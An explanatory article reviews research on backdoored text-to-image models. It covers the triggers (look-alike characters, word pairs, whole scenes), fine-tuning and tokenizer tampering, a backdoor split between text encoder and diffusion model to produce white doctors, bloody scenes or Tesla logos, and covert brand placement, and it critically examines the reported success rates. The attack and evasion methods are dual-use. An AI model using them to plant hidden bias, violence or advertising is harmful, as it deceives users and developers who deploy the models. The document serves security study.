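# Backdoored text-to-image models: producing biased, harmful or advertising images on demand

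## How an image generator can carry a hidden behaviour

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most security research on the subject uses Stable Diffusion, which anyone has been able to download since 2022. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in the model that appears only under conditions an attacker chose. The trigger is the feature of the prompt that activates the backdoor, and it can be a character, a word, a pair of words or even a meaning. The model draws what the user described unless the prompt contains the trigger, in which case the picture includes something the attacker wanted, such as a brand's logo, a biased portrait of a politician or a violent scene.

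Researchers have built backdoored text-to-image models since 2022, at first mainly to find out whether it could be done, and they succeeded with fairly modest resources. It is harder to say what an attacker gains from the altered images, though brand exposure and propaganda are two examples. The gain depends partly on where in the model the behaviour sits and on what triggers it.

### From prompt to picture

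A tokenizer first cuts a prompt such as "A dog on the bench" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. Stable Diffusion's tokenizer, for example, splits "I love diffusion" into "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion" (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*). The tokenizer works on character codes. A Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "o" look the same on a screen but have different codes, so replacing one with the other changes the series of numbers that the rest of the model receives.

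The next part of the generator is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors (rows of numbers) that the image-making part can use. Prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions.

The diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the encoded prompt, and a decoder converts the result into a picture (*What the DAAM*, 2022). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues ran these steps on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because working on every pixel took too much computing (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, 2021). Stable Diffusion follows their design.

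The words reach the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the unfinished image, $K$ and $V$ come from the encoded prompt, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{T}$ scores how relevant each token is to each region of the image. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and each region receives a blend of the vectors in $V$ using those weights. A region that is turning into an animal receives mostly the vector for "dog", and the region under it receives mostly the vector for "bench". Published attacks tamper with the text encoder, with the matrices that compute $K$ and $V$, or with the denoising network as a whole.

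The network acquires its skill from captioned pictures, some 5 billion of them in the case of Stable Diffusion 2.0. Training adds noise to a picture, has the network guess the noise, and adjusts the network to shrink the error. The quantity to shrink is the denoising loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the latent of a training picture and $c$ is its encoded caption. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the step number $t$, also random, sets how much noise is added. The noisy latent is $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the picture remains at late steps. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, predicts the noise. The squared double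 bars add up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures, captions, noise and steps. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the network, whereas Stable Diffusion keeps a ready-made encoder fixed.

This formula doesn't test whether a caption is true. The network uses the caption only to help guess the noise. If the pictures with "dog" in their captions show cats, the word shifts the guess towards cats, and the loss falls just as well as it would if they showed dogs.

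At generation time the association grows stronger. The network makes one guess with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $s \ge 1$ sets the strength. A larger $s$ strengthens whatever the model associates with a word, including planted associations.

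### How fine-tuning changes what a word evokes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. People do it for harmless reasons, such as adding a drawing style or their own products. It can use the same loss as the original training, which doesn't measure whether the training data is true.

*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) exploits this with pairs of ordinary words. *AutoDebias* (2025) gives an example of the method in which the training images for captions containing both "president" and "writing" show a bald man in a red tie, but the captions mention neither the baldness nor the tie. The network can then lower its loss only by associating the tie with the two words together. A user who later types both words gets the tie without asking for it.

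An attack on one word can also affect pictures for other words. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used a small set of pet photographs to reproduce Nightshade, a 2024 attack that uses mislabelled pictures. They attacked the word "dog" to make it produce pictures of cats. Pictures generated from untouched prompts about cats also matched those prompts less well than before.

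Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make it possible to fine-tune a model by training far fewer weights. A network stores much of what it has learned in large matrices of weights. LoRA keeps such a matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so that the model computes with $W+BA$. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, while a rank-4 correction to it has 8,000. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, planted backdoors in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 by training at most 11.4 million adapter weights, compared with 5.6 billion for the full encoders.

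An attacker can also plant a backdoor without using any images. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the matrices that compute $K$ and $V$, using text prompts alone, so that a chosen description produced the same keys and values as a different one.

### Accident, poisoning, backdoor, misuse

A clean model, meaning the same model without the planted behaviour, still reproduces patterns from its training pictures, and some of these look a lot like backdoors. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) starts from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character in a prompt could push unaltered models towards biased images. The models had learned this by accident, but someone who saw it in a downloaded model could easily suspect sabotage. The obvious check is to run the same prompt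 through the clean model and compare the images.

Data poisoning means planting a behaviour by altering the training data rather than the model itself. A poisoner has to wait for somebody else to train on the poisoned images and cannot control the rest of the training data. An attacker who has the model's weights is in a much stronger position because they can fine-tune the model, test the result, try again and publish the finished file.

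Poisoned data can produce a backdoor, and the literature uses the terms "poisoning" and "backdoor" loosely. Zhai and colleagues use "data poisoning" in their paper's title but assume an attacker who controls the training process. Their success rates measure a backdoor placed in the weights, not the effect of a few poisoned images on the web.

Misuse, such as asking a clean model for propaganda and posting the result, involves no hidden behaviour. The distinction between misuse and a backdoor attack is less clear in one case that Zhai and colleagues raise, where someone plants a backdoor to get sexual images past a content filter with an innocent-looking prompt. The attacker and the user may then be the same person, and the victim is whoever runs the filter.

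### The early demonstrations, 2022 and 2023

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting put a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by altering only its text encoder. In one example, replacing an "o" in a prompt about boats on a lake with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same makes the model produce pictures of the singer Rick Astley, a reference to the internet prank of rickrolling, in which a link unexpectedly leads to one of his music videos. The researchers trained the encoder with a two-part loss. One part pulled the encoding of a prompt containing the trigger towards the encoding of the attacker's description, and the other kept the encodings of ordinary prompts close to the originals.

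Some of the backdoors tested replaced the prompt altogether, while others kept it and added an attribute, such as making the picture black and white. The triggers included look-alike letters, emoji and ordinary words. One altered encoder attached extra attributes to the word "male".

Struppek and colleagues did not report a success rate (the share of generated images that show what the attacker wanted) because they thought the effect was too qualitative. They relied largely on similarity measures, including the CLIP score, which automatically rates how well an image matches its prompt. By that measure, an encoder with 32 separate backdoors still reliably produced the target content. However, some images kept traces of the original prompt, and it was harder to add attributes to celebrities with a very distinctive look. In their 2026 comparison of attacks, Chen, Jiang and colleagues calculated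 a success rate of 97.56% for the method.

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one. Chen, Jeong and colleagues applied the Rickrolling method to the newer model and found that the number of encoders an attacker must alter depends on the target. Replacing the whole picture succeeded 70% of the time with two encoders altered and 98% with all three. Swapping a dog for another object took only one encoder and worked every time. Changing the style took two and also worked every time, but changing what the figures in a scene were doing succeeded at most about 76% of the time. The clean model scored zero on every target. The test sets were small, with 50 prompts each for whole-picture and style targets, but the results show clearly enough that additional encoders hinder replacing the whole picture far more than changing part of it.

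A planted style can affect the images from ordinary prompts that resemble it, although the 2022 paper claimed that ordinary prompts were practically unharmed. When Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white style with the Rickrolling method, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", typed without the trigger, produced a colour image. The match between image and text fell by as much as a third for prompts near the target style but hardly changed for unrelated ones, so an average over general captions hides the damage. When the target was a dog instead of a style, they found no significant overall shift (p = 0.83). A careful user might therefore notice a planted style by accident, but would be less likely to notice a planted object.

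BadT2I, the attack in Zhai and colleagues' 2023 paper, altered the denoising network and left the text encoder unchanged. Its usual trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character. With a pixel target, the backdoored model put a fixed patch, such as a small landscape or a drawn face, in the upper left corner of the picture. With an object target, it replaced one object with another, such as a dog with a cat or a motorbike with a bicycle. With a style target, it made the picture a black-and-white photograph, a watercolour or an oil painting.

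To make the model add a patch to its images, one attack trained it with the ordinary denoising loss on pictures that already contained the patch, with the trigger in their captions. To change objects or styles, the attack trained the model to match a frozen clean copy's output for the attacker's wording. For example, given "dog" plus the trigger, the altered model predicted the noise that the clean copy would predict for "cat". Images from ordinary prompts kept their quality on the standard measure.

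Zhai and colleagues measured success with judge models, which are AI models that classify each generated image as a successful attack or a failed one. The patches appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of images. The object swaps worked 65.8% and 73% of the time, and the styles 60.1% to 75.7%. The patches, which carry the least meaning, were therefore the easiest change to plant. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 53.6% when they re-tested BadT2I.

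Researchers observed in 2023 that a model with the dog-to-cat backdoor also turned a triggered "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The backdoor was linked to something closer to the meaning of "dog" than to its spelling.

### What sets a backdoor off

A rare token typically activated the backdoor in these early experiments, and *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) still describes this as the normal form. An attacker who wants to reach strangers needs a trigger that strangers would write in their prompts. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) built both triggered models and models whose output was biased with or without a trigger. Poisoning that affects the output for any kind of prompt is called a trigger-free attack.

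| Kind of trigger | Example | Would an innocent user type it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | A zero-width space (Zhai and colleagues) | Practically never |
| Look-alike character | A Cyrillic "o" in "dog" (Chen, Jeong and colleagues) | Almost never in an English prompt |
| Ordinary word | "male" (Struppek and colleagues) | Often |
| Word pair | "president" with "writing" (*AutoDebias*) | Now and then |
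| Meaning | A cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, in any wording (Chen, Jiang and colleagues) | Seldom, but with no help from the attacker |
| None | Bias towards a chosen subject regardless of trigger (*Quantifying Bias*) | Every prompt will do |

The last column is a judgement about how people write, not a measurement. Users are unlikely to type the rare string or the look-alike character, so these triggers need another way into the prompt, such as a prompt-rewriting tool that inserts the character or a prompt that users copy from a website. The other kinds can appear in prompts that users write themselves.

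Triggers made of common words are prone to leakage, where the planted behaviour appears when only part of the trigger is present. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as a trigger, the patch also appeared for prompts containing only some of those words. They fixed this by changing the training, but the backdoor then worked only when the full phrase came at the very start of the prompt, where few people would put it. *FameBias* (2024), which plants bias by altering the numbers that represent chosen words, avoids common words for a similar reason and instead tries the tools of a profession as triggers.

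Chen, Jiang and colleagues used a whole scene, described in any wording, as the trigger, and their results show the trade-off. The backdoor fired on all 100 paraphrases held back for testing. In a first version on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it also fired on 77.8% of prompts with part of the scene missing. A penalty for firing on incomplete scenes cut this to 3%, but that figure was measured on the kind of fragments used to build the penalty. On rewritten prompts that lacked only the garden, the backdoor still fired 17.8% of the time, and 30% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. This leakage might suit an advertiser because it brings extra exposure, but each stray activation could also lead somebody to notice the backdoor.

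Researchers have started to study triggers that people would ordinarily type, but they still use ones that people wouldn't. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, a defence paper from September 2026, tests against "beautiful cat" and "cool car", which anybody might write, as well as the zero-width space and the Cyrillic "o".

### Why control alone pays little

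A backdoor that turns boats into Rick Astley proves that the attacker controls the output, but it is hard to see who would pay for it. A user who asked for boats will notice the mistake and either try again or drop the model. Replacing a dog with a cat has much the same problem. *Quantifying Bias* made the related point in 2023 that a backdoor is easy to detect if every trigger leads to the same output.

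An advertiser or propagandist needs the user to keep the picture. If someone asks for a man jogging and gets a man jogging in a Nike shirt, they have no reason to complain and may put the picture on a website, where other people will see the shirt. *AutoDebias* uses forced Nike shirts as its example of product placement, and adds that such small changes could shape what people think through repeated exposure. Counting the shirts in generated images cannot test that claim about viewers.

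To be profitable, an attack must make the planted feature appear in an image that still fits the prompt. *FameBias* measured these two conditions separately. With tools as triggers, the planted bias appeared in 36% of images on average, and 93% showed a person holding the tool named in the prompt. If both figures cover the same images, between 29% and 36% met both conditions. A complete override like the one in *Rickrolling* can produce the planted feature close to 100% of the time, but it replaces what the prompt asked for by design. The same 2022 paper also described attacks that add an attribute to the image. These got less attention than the override, but they are a closer precursor to a commercial attack.

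Attackers who want to shock are the exception. A violent or sexual picture harms both the person who sees it and the company whose model produced it precisely because it does not fit the harmless prompt. Struppek and colleagues warned that a single such image could be enough to harm some viewers.

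## One attack with three goals: racial bias, violent images and a brand logo

Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, used one method to produce three results that a practical attacker might want: a social bias, a shocking picture and free advertising. Unusually, the attacker hides half of the backdoor in the text encoder and half in the diffusion model, and neither half has much effect without the other.

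The attack exploits the way developers often build their own image generators. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so they download a text encoder and a diffusion model from a site such as Hugging Face and join the two. One developer might want an encoder that handles Chinese prompts, and another might want a diffusion model that draws in a particular style. The parts are compatible because they derive from the same original models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes both parts and fully controls their training.

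### A marker shared by two parts

When the trigger appears in a prompt, the altered text encoder produces nearly the same list of vectors as a clean one, but replaces the first vector with a fixed pattern that serves as a marker. The altered diffusion model draws the attacker's content when it receives the marker. With a clean encoder, which never produces the marker, the altered diffusion model should behave normally. A clean diffusion model paired with the altered encoder should draw roughly what the user described, because it was never trained on the marker.

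The other vectors still encode the prompt. Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.93 between the encodings of triggered and clean prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.26 for the Rickrolling method, which can replace the prompt's encoding with that of a different description. This is probably why the newer method can add a logo to a car and still keep the car in the image.

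The attacker trains the two halves separately, each with a two-part loss like the one in Rickrolling. The loss for the text encoder is

$$L_{\text{text}}=\alpha\,d\big(T'(y^*),\,e^*\big)+(1-\alpha)\,d\big(T'(y),\,T(y)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the clean encoder, $T'$ is the altered copy, $y$ is an ordinary prompt, and $y^*$ is the same prompt with the trigger. The target $e^*$ is the clean encoding with the marker written into it, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between two encodings. The first term shrinks as the altered encoder learns to produce the marker, and the second shrinks as it learns to match the clean encoder on ordinary prompts. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts.

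The loss for the diffusion model is

$$L_{\text{image}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z^*_t,t,e^*)\right\rVert_2^2\right]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z^*_t$ is the noisy latent of a picture that the attacker chose, $c$ is the clean encoding of an ordinary prompt, and $\epsilon_0$ is a frozen copy of the clean network. The first term is the usual denoising loss, except that the attacker's picture and the marked encoding replace a normal picture and its caption. The second term penalises differences between the altered network's predictions and the clean network's on ordinary prompts. A larger $\beta$ gives the attack more weight relative to normal behaviour.

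The trade-off was mild in practice. When Jiang and colleagues planted a fixed picture and raised both weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the similarity between the output and the planted picture rose from 0.936 to 0.963, where 1 means identical. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 26.5 to 25.1, compared with 26.9 for the clean model. The researchers call the effect of the weights significant, but the attack worked at every setting they tried and the model remained usable.

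### How dormant is the dormant half?

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the word "McDonald" or a Cyrillic "a" as the trigger. The target was either a fixed cartoon or the style of Van Gogh. Jiang and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise the style. With both altered parts in place, it detected the style in 93.85% of images when the trigger was the word and 94.24% when it was the letter.

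They then replaced the altered text encoder with a clean one and kept the triggers in the prompts. The classifier now detected the style in 8.61% and 4.87% of images. The fixed cartoon virtually disappeared, and similarity to it fell from about 0.95 to 0.12 or less.

The style figures are low but hard to interpret, because the paper gives no matching figure for a fully clean model. The classifier was more than 98% accurate on its own data, so its mistakes are unlikely to account for all of the 8.61%. Some of the planted style may have appeared in images that should have been normal. The 2024 version of the paper claims the same result for the opposite pairing, an altered encoder with a clean diffusion model, but gives no figures.

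In a later revision, the researchers combined each of three text encoders with each of three diffusion models, including versions that other people had fine-tuned for anime. All nine pairings produced the fixed picture, with similarities between 0.93 and 0.96. A single model could also hold ten separate backdoors with only a slight loss of effectiveness. An attacker could therefore plausibly plant backdoors for all three practical goals in the same text encoder and diffusion model, although the ten tested backdoors produced fixed pictures and Van Gogh styles.

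### The three practical goals

The 2024 version illustrated the practical goals with a few example images. The revision added a count in appendix D. For each goal, Jiang and colleagues generated 100 images and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to judge them.

| Trigger | Intended result | Question for GPT-4o | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | A white male doctor | Is the doctor white? | 97% |
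| "dog" | A violent, bloody scene | Does the image contain bloody content? | 98% |
| "electric car" | An electric car with a Tesla logo | Does the car have a Tesla logo? | 94% |

All three rates are high, and the differences between them mean little with 100 images per goal. The triggers are also words that ordinary users type.

However, the researchers did not ask GPT-4o the same questions about images from a clean model. The clean rate is the share of a clean model's images that show the attacker's content anyway. Subtracting it from the success rate gives the lift, in percentage points, which is the increase due to the backdoor. Without a clean rate, a 97% success rate could reflect a powerful attack or a model that already produced the attacker's content most of the time.

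This hardly matters for violence. A clean model given the prompt "a dog" draws a dog, and the paper's clean examples are all harmless. If the clean model's rate of violent images is close to zero, the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 98%.

The logo result is less certain. The clean examples show unbranded electric cars, which suggests that a clean model rarely adds the logo, but there are too few examples to establish how often it does. Many web photographs of electric cars show Teslas, so a clean model may have learned their shape and sometimes their badge. GPT-4o might also mistake a blurry badge for a Tesla logo when the car has a Tesla's outline. Both effects would inflate the 94%, though probably not by much.

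### Why the doctor result is the hardest to read

Clean image generators already draw a lot of white doctors. The paper's example images from the clean model show doctors of various racial backgrounds, but a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of a larger sample, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that lighter-skinned men were the majority of Stable Diffusion's subjects in every high-paying job.

The nearest figures for the clean rate vary widely. Naik and Nushi's *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that when the first generation of Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "person", at least 70% of the people it drew looked white. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) gives an average of 56.7% across a range of occupations for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that more than half of Stable Diffusion's occupational portraits looked Asian and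 5% looked Black, so less than 45% could have looked white.

The lift is about 27 points, about 40 points or more than 52, depending on which of these three figures is closest to the true rate for doctors. None of the figures is for doctors alone, and the studies sorted faces into racial groups in different ways. At the lowest estimate, the backdoor mostly strengthens a tendency the model already has, while at the highest it changes what a typical doctor looks like in the images.

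Using GPT-4o as the judge adds some uncertainty. Naik and Nushi compared human and automatic labels for Stable Diffusion's pictures of people at work and found a correlation of 0.99 for gender but 0.89 for whether someone was white. They used a different system, but GPT-4o could have similar trouble identifying race. Jiang and colleagues justify their choice of judge by citing other papers that use one, and they report no comparison with human viewers.

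The attacker wanted white male doctors, but the researchers asked GPT-4o only whether the doctor was white, so the 97% would include white women. In the 2024 version, the prompt printed above the example images is "a male doctor", so the images cannot show whether the backdoor would have produced a man if the user hadn't asked for one.

The male share depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated women in 8.8% of images when the prompt asked for a portrait photo of a doctor, and in 53.4% when it asked for a doctor at work. The clean rate therefore has to come from exactly the same prompts as the success rate, because a figure from another study could be off by 40 points or more.

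Several newer models already draw doctors as mostly male, so an attacker can add very little male bias. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that about 90% of the doctors generated by the larger Stable Diffusion XL were men. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that 98 of 100 surgeons and 99 of 100 cardiologists generated by a clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 were men. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that HiDream-I1-Dev, another recent generator, also drew doctors as predominantly male and over-represented light skin. A backdoor that made every surgeon male in Stable Diffusion 3.5 could have a 100% success rate while raising the share of men by only two percentage points.

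A backdoor has more room to increase racial bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found an average white share of 62.0% across occupations for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so a backdoor on that model could still add up to 38 points. It would also be hard to recognise as sabotage, because a developer who notices that all the doctors are white will probably blame the training data, which is the usual cause, and may not investigate further.

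### What the case study leaves unmeasured

The question about blood does not require a dog to be in the picture. The questions about the doctor and the car assume that the right subject is there, but they do not test whether the image fits the rest of the prompt. This fit matters to an advertiser, who needs the user to keep the picture.

The case study has no test for leakage either. The trigger "electric car" consists of two common words, but the appendix gives no rate for "car" or "electric guitar". It also gives none for "nurse" or "puppy", which are close in meaning to the other two triggers. Jiang and colleagues measured dormancy and the quality of ordinary images only for the fixed picture and the Van Gogh style, so they report only a success rate for the three practical goals.

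All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or variants that the paper treats as closely related. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, so it is unclear whether a marker from one altered encoder would be enough to control the image.

### What the attacker gains and loses by splitting the backdoor

The split lets an attacker target particular developers. To harm makers of Chinese-language anime generators, for example, the attacker could alter one Chinese text encoder and one anime diffusion model. A developer who downloaded only one of them would, in principle, see nothing wrong. The targeting is still imprecise because the attacker has to guess which parts the victim will choose.

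Splitting the backdoor also delays discovery. A hosting site that tests an uploaded diffusion model with the standard text encoder will see normal pictures, even if it tests the trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a similar advantage in BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models that stays inactive until the user customises the model. Most of the poisoned models passed security scans before customisation, and the trigger worked close to 99% of the time afterwards.

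This protection ends when a developer joins the two altered parts. With "dog" as the trigger, the developer would probably see violent images in the first round of testing. The white doctors and the Tesla logos could go unnoticed for much longer, because neither would look like a malfunction. Dormancy therefore helps the violent backdoor most, but only until the parts are joined. The researchers also tried existing detectors on the complete model, and these caught the fixed picture far more easily than the Van Gogh style.

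Splitting the backdoor between the encoder and the diffusion model means that fewer developers end up with a working copy. Suppose that 1% of developers download the altered encoder and 1% download the altered diffusion model. If the two choices are unrelated, only one developer in 10,000 gets both. The attacker could raise that share to at most 1% by recommending the parts as a set, but then anyone checking them would have a reason to test them together. Publishing several altered encoders and diffusion models that share a marker would also raise the share, since any pairing could then activate the backdoor.

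The extra work adds little time. In the revised paper, training both halves in parallel took 63 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 51 minutes for altering the diffusion model alone.

This suits advertising poorly because an advertiser profits in proportion to the number of people who see the logo, and much the same is true of propaganda. A backdoor in a complete model that people download and use unchanged would serve both goals better. The split makes more sense for sabotage, where violent pictures from a single company's product could do enough damage. None of the three goals technically requires the split, either. Jiang and colleagues argue that altering the text encoder alone cannot force a specific, fixed picture, but a white doctor or a Tesla logo is easy to describe in words, and an encoder-only attack can steer a model towards a description. Jiang's later work with Chen and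 colleagues, the 2026 attack with a whole scene as its trigger, does not use the split.

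## Ordinary product words that bring up a chosen brand

In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) built what appears to be the first attack designed to hide advertising in a complete image generator. Their altered generators produce images with McDonald's branding when the prompt includes "burger", Starbucks branding for "coffee" and Coca-Cola branding for "drink".

The researchers imagine a fast-food corporation, X-Co, that promises a technology company, Y-Tech, extra advertising revenue. In return, Y-Tech makes its image generator add X-Co's branding to most pictures whose prompts contain the word "burger", and keeps the branding subtle to avoid a backlash. Y-Tech owns the generator, so it doesn't have to trick anyone into downloading a tampered file. The researchers also consider a more conventional attacker, who publishes an altered generator and waits for people to use it.

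Paid product placement in generated images is an attack only when it is secret, since *DiffAuction* (2026) proposes auctioning such placements as an ordinary business. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) gives the example of an interior designer who asks a generator to reimagine a room and unknowingly receives a particular firm's furniture.

### Three places to insert the brand

The simplest version alters the tokenizer. A short piece of added code looks for the number that stands for "burger" and adds the brand's tokens beside it or replaces it with them. The rest of the generator then works from a prompt that mentions McDonald's, although the user never typed the name. No weights change, so the generator behaves as before on every other prompt. Vice and colleagues point out that a specialist could easily find the code, while most users of a large software package would not. If a website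 runs the generator on its own computers, even a specialist couldn't inspect the code, so this method would be enough for Y-Tech.

Another version fine-tunes the text encoder on branded pictures with unbranded captions, so that the encoding of "burger" moves towards that of a McDonald's burger. An attacker can also leave the text encoder unchanged and fine-tune the diffusion model on the same kind of data. Both changes are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them. This suits an attacker who has to publish the generator and can't control the software around it.

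The team assembled a dataset called Marketable Foods to supply the branded pictures. It holds 1,376 stock photographs with clear logos: 257 of McDonald's burgers, 501 of Starbucks coffee and 618 of Coca-Cola drinks.

### Counting the logos

Vice and colleagues took their test prompts from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, choosing captions that contained the three product words. They generated about 21,000 images with Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, three generators of the time.

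The researchers used two models to evaluate the images. A clean copy of CLIP classified each image as the product, the brand or anything else. BLIP, a captioning model, then described each image in a caption as long as the original prompt, and the researchers counted how often the caption named the brand.

| Generator | Altered part | Success rate by classifier | Lift | Success rate by caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
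| Stable Diffusion | Tokenizer | 47% | 33 points | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | 88% | 74 points | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion model | 76% | 61 points | 25% |
| Kandinsky | Tokenizer | 70% | 53 points | 20% |
| Kandinsky | Text encoder | 69% | 52 points | 25% |
| Kandinsky | Diffusion model | 60% | 43 points | 29% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Tokenizer | 88% | 66 points | 34% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Text encoder | 71% | 49 points | 17% |
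| DeepFloyd-IF | Diffusion model | 67% | 45 points | 8% |

The lift in this table comes from clean rates that the paper's main results give only indirectly, as multipliers. For Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a success rate of 87.87% and a multiplier of 6.15 imply a clean rate of 14.3%. The diffusion model's figures, 75.67% and 5.30, imply the same clean rate. But the tokenizer's figures, 47.22% and 2.30, imply 20.5%, which can't be right because all three attacks start from the same clean generator.

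With a clean rate of 14.3%, the tokenizer's multiplier should be about 3.3. The printed 2.30 may be a misprint, or it may be the increase over the clean rate, since 3.30 minus 1 is 2.30. All three attacks on Stable Diffusion imply the same clean value, 0.2373, for the classifier's average confidence that an image showed the brand, which is evidence that they also share a clean rate. The multipliers for the other two generators are consistent, with clean rates of about 17% for Kandinsky and 22% for DeepFloyd-IF.

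According to the abstract, the backdoors increase the bias towards the brands more than fivefold. This holds for only two of the nine attacks, both on Stable Diffusion, where the clean rate was lowest. The tokenizer attack on DeepFloyd-IF had almost the same success rate as the best attack on Stable Diffusion, but a multiplier of only 3.99. An advertiser cares about how many more pictures show a logo, and by that measure the two attacks are much closer, with increases of 66 percentage points on DeepFloyd-IF and 74 on Stable Diffusion.

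The result for DeepFloyd-IF's tokenizer also shows that an attacker may need to teach a generator very little. DeepFloyd-IF had evidently learned during its original training what the three brands look like, so adding their names to the prompt was enough.

Ordinary words worked about as reliably as rare strings. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion, the researchers used rare strings such as "C47" as triggers for the same three brands, and the classifier detected the brand in 87.0% of images, compared with 87.9% for "burger", "coffee" and "drink".

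### How visible was the brand?

Captions named the brand far less often than the classifier detected it. The difference was largest for DeepFloyd-IF's diffusion model, where the classifier detected the brand 67% of the time and captions named it 8% of the time. On Kandinsky, the attack on the diffusion model was the least effective as measured by the classifier but the most effective as measured by captions.

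The classifier had only three classes, so it might well label an unmarked burger in red and yellow paper "McDonald's" rather than "burger", and the success rate would count that as an advertisement. Captions can err in the other direction, because a dozen words cover the main contents of the picture and can easily omit a small logo on a cup. The share of images in which a person would recognise the brand probably lies between the two figures, which are 39% and 88% for Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

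A later experiment by the same team suggests that the classifier labelled images as branded too readily. For *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the team captioned images that a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from COCO prompts containing the same three words. The captions never mentioned McDonald's or Coca-Cola and mentioned Starbucks once. Yet the classifier in the 2023 experiment put 14% of a clean Stable Diffusion's images in the brand class. Many of those images probably had a brand's colours or typical setting but no readable logo, and the same is likely true of some images from the altered generators.

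A covert advertiser wants people to recognise the brand without wondering why it is there, so an image with a faint logo can still be a success. *DiffAuction* rates how prominent the product is separately from how recognisable the brand is and how well it fits the scene. A success rate based on a single yes-or-no judgement can't measure these qualities separately.

### What happened to the rest of the picture

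Vice and colleagues checked whether users who asked for a burger still got one. They measured what they call robustness, the share of images that the classifier assigned to either the product or the brand. Robustness rose from about 75% in the clean Stable Diffusion to 95% after the attack on its text encoder, which they take as evidence that the generator still draws what people ask for.

The measure is too lenient to prove that. An image of a McDonald's sign with no burger would count as a success. The rise is also a little suspicious. About a quarter of the clean images belonged to neither class, presumably because many COCO captions mention a drink or a burger only in passing, but after the attack only 5% did. The altered generator may have moved the product into the foreground of scenes where the user wanted it in the background.

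*Quantifying Bias* gives a better view of the side effects. The team used branded backdoors to test general measures of bias, because they knew in advance which way the altered generators leaned. Besides the clean and triggered versions, they tested an extreme one that could show brands without the trigger. One of their measures compares the things named in a prompt with those named in the caption of the resulting image:

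$$H_J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{|X_i\cap Y_i|}{|X_i\cup Y_i|}\right)$$

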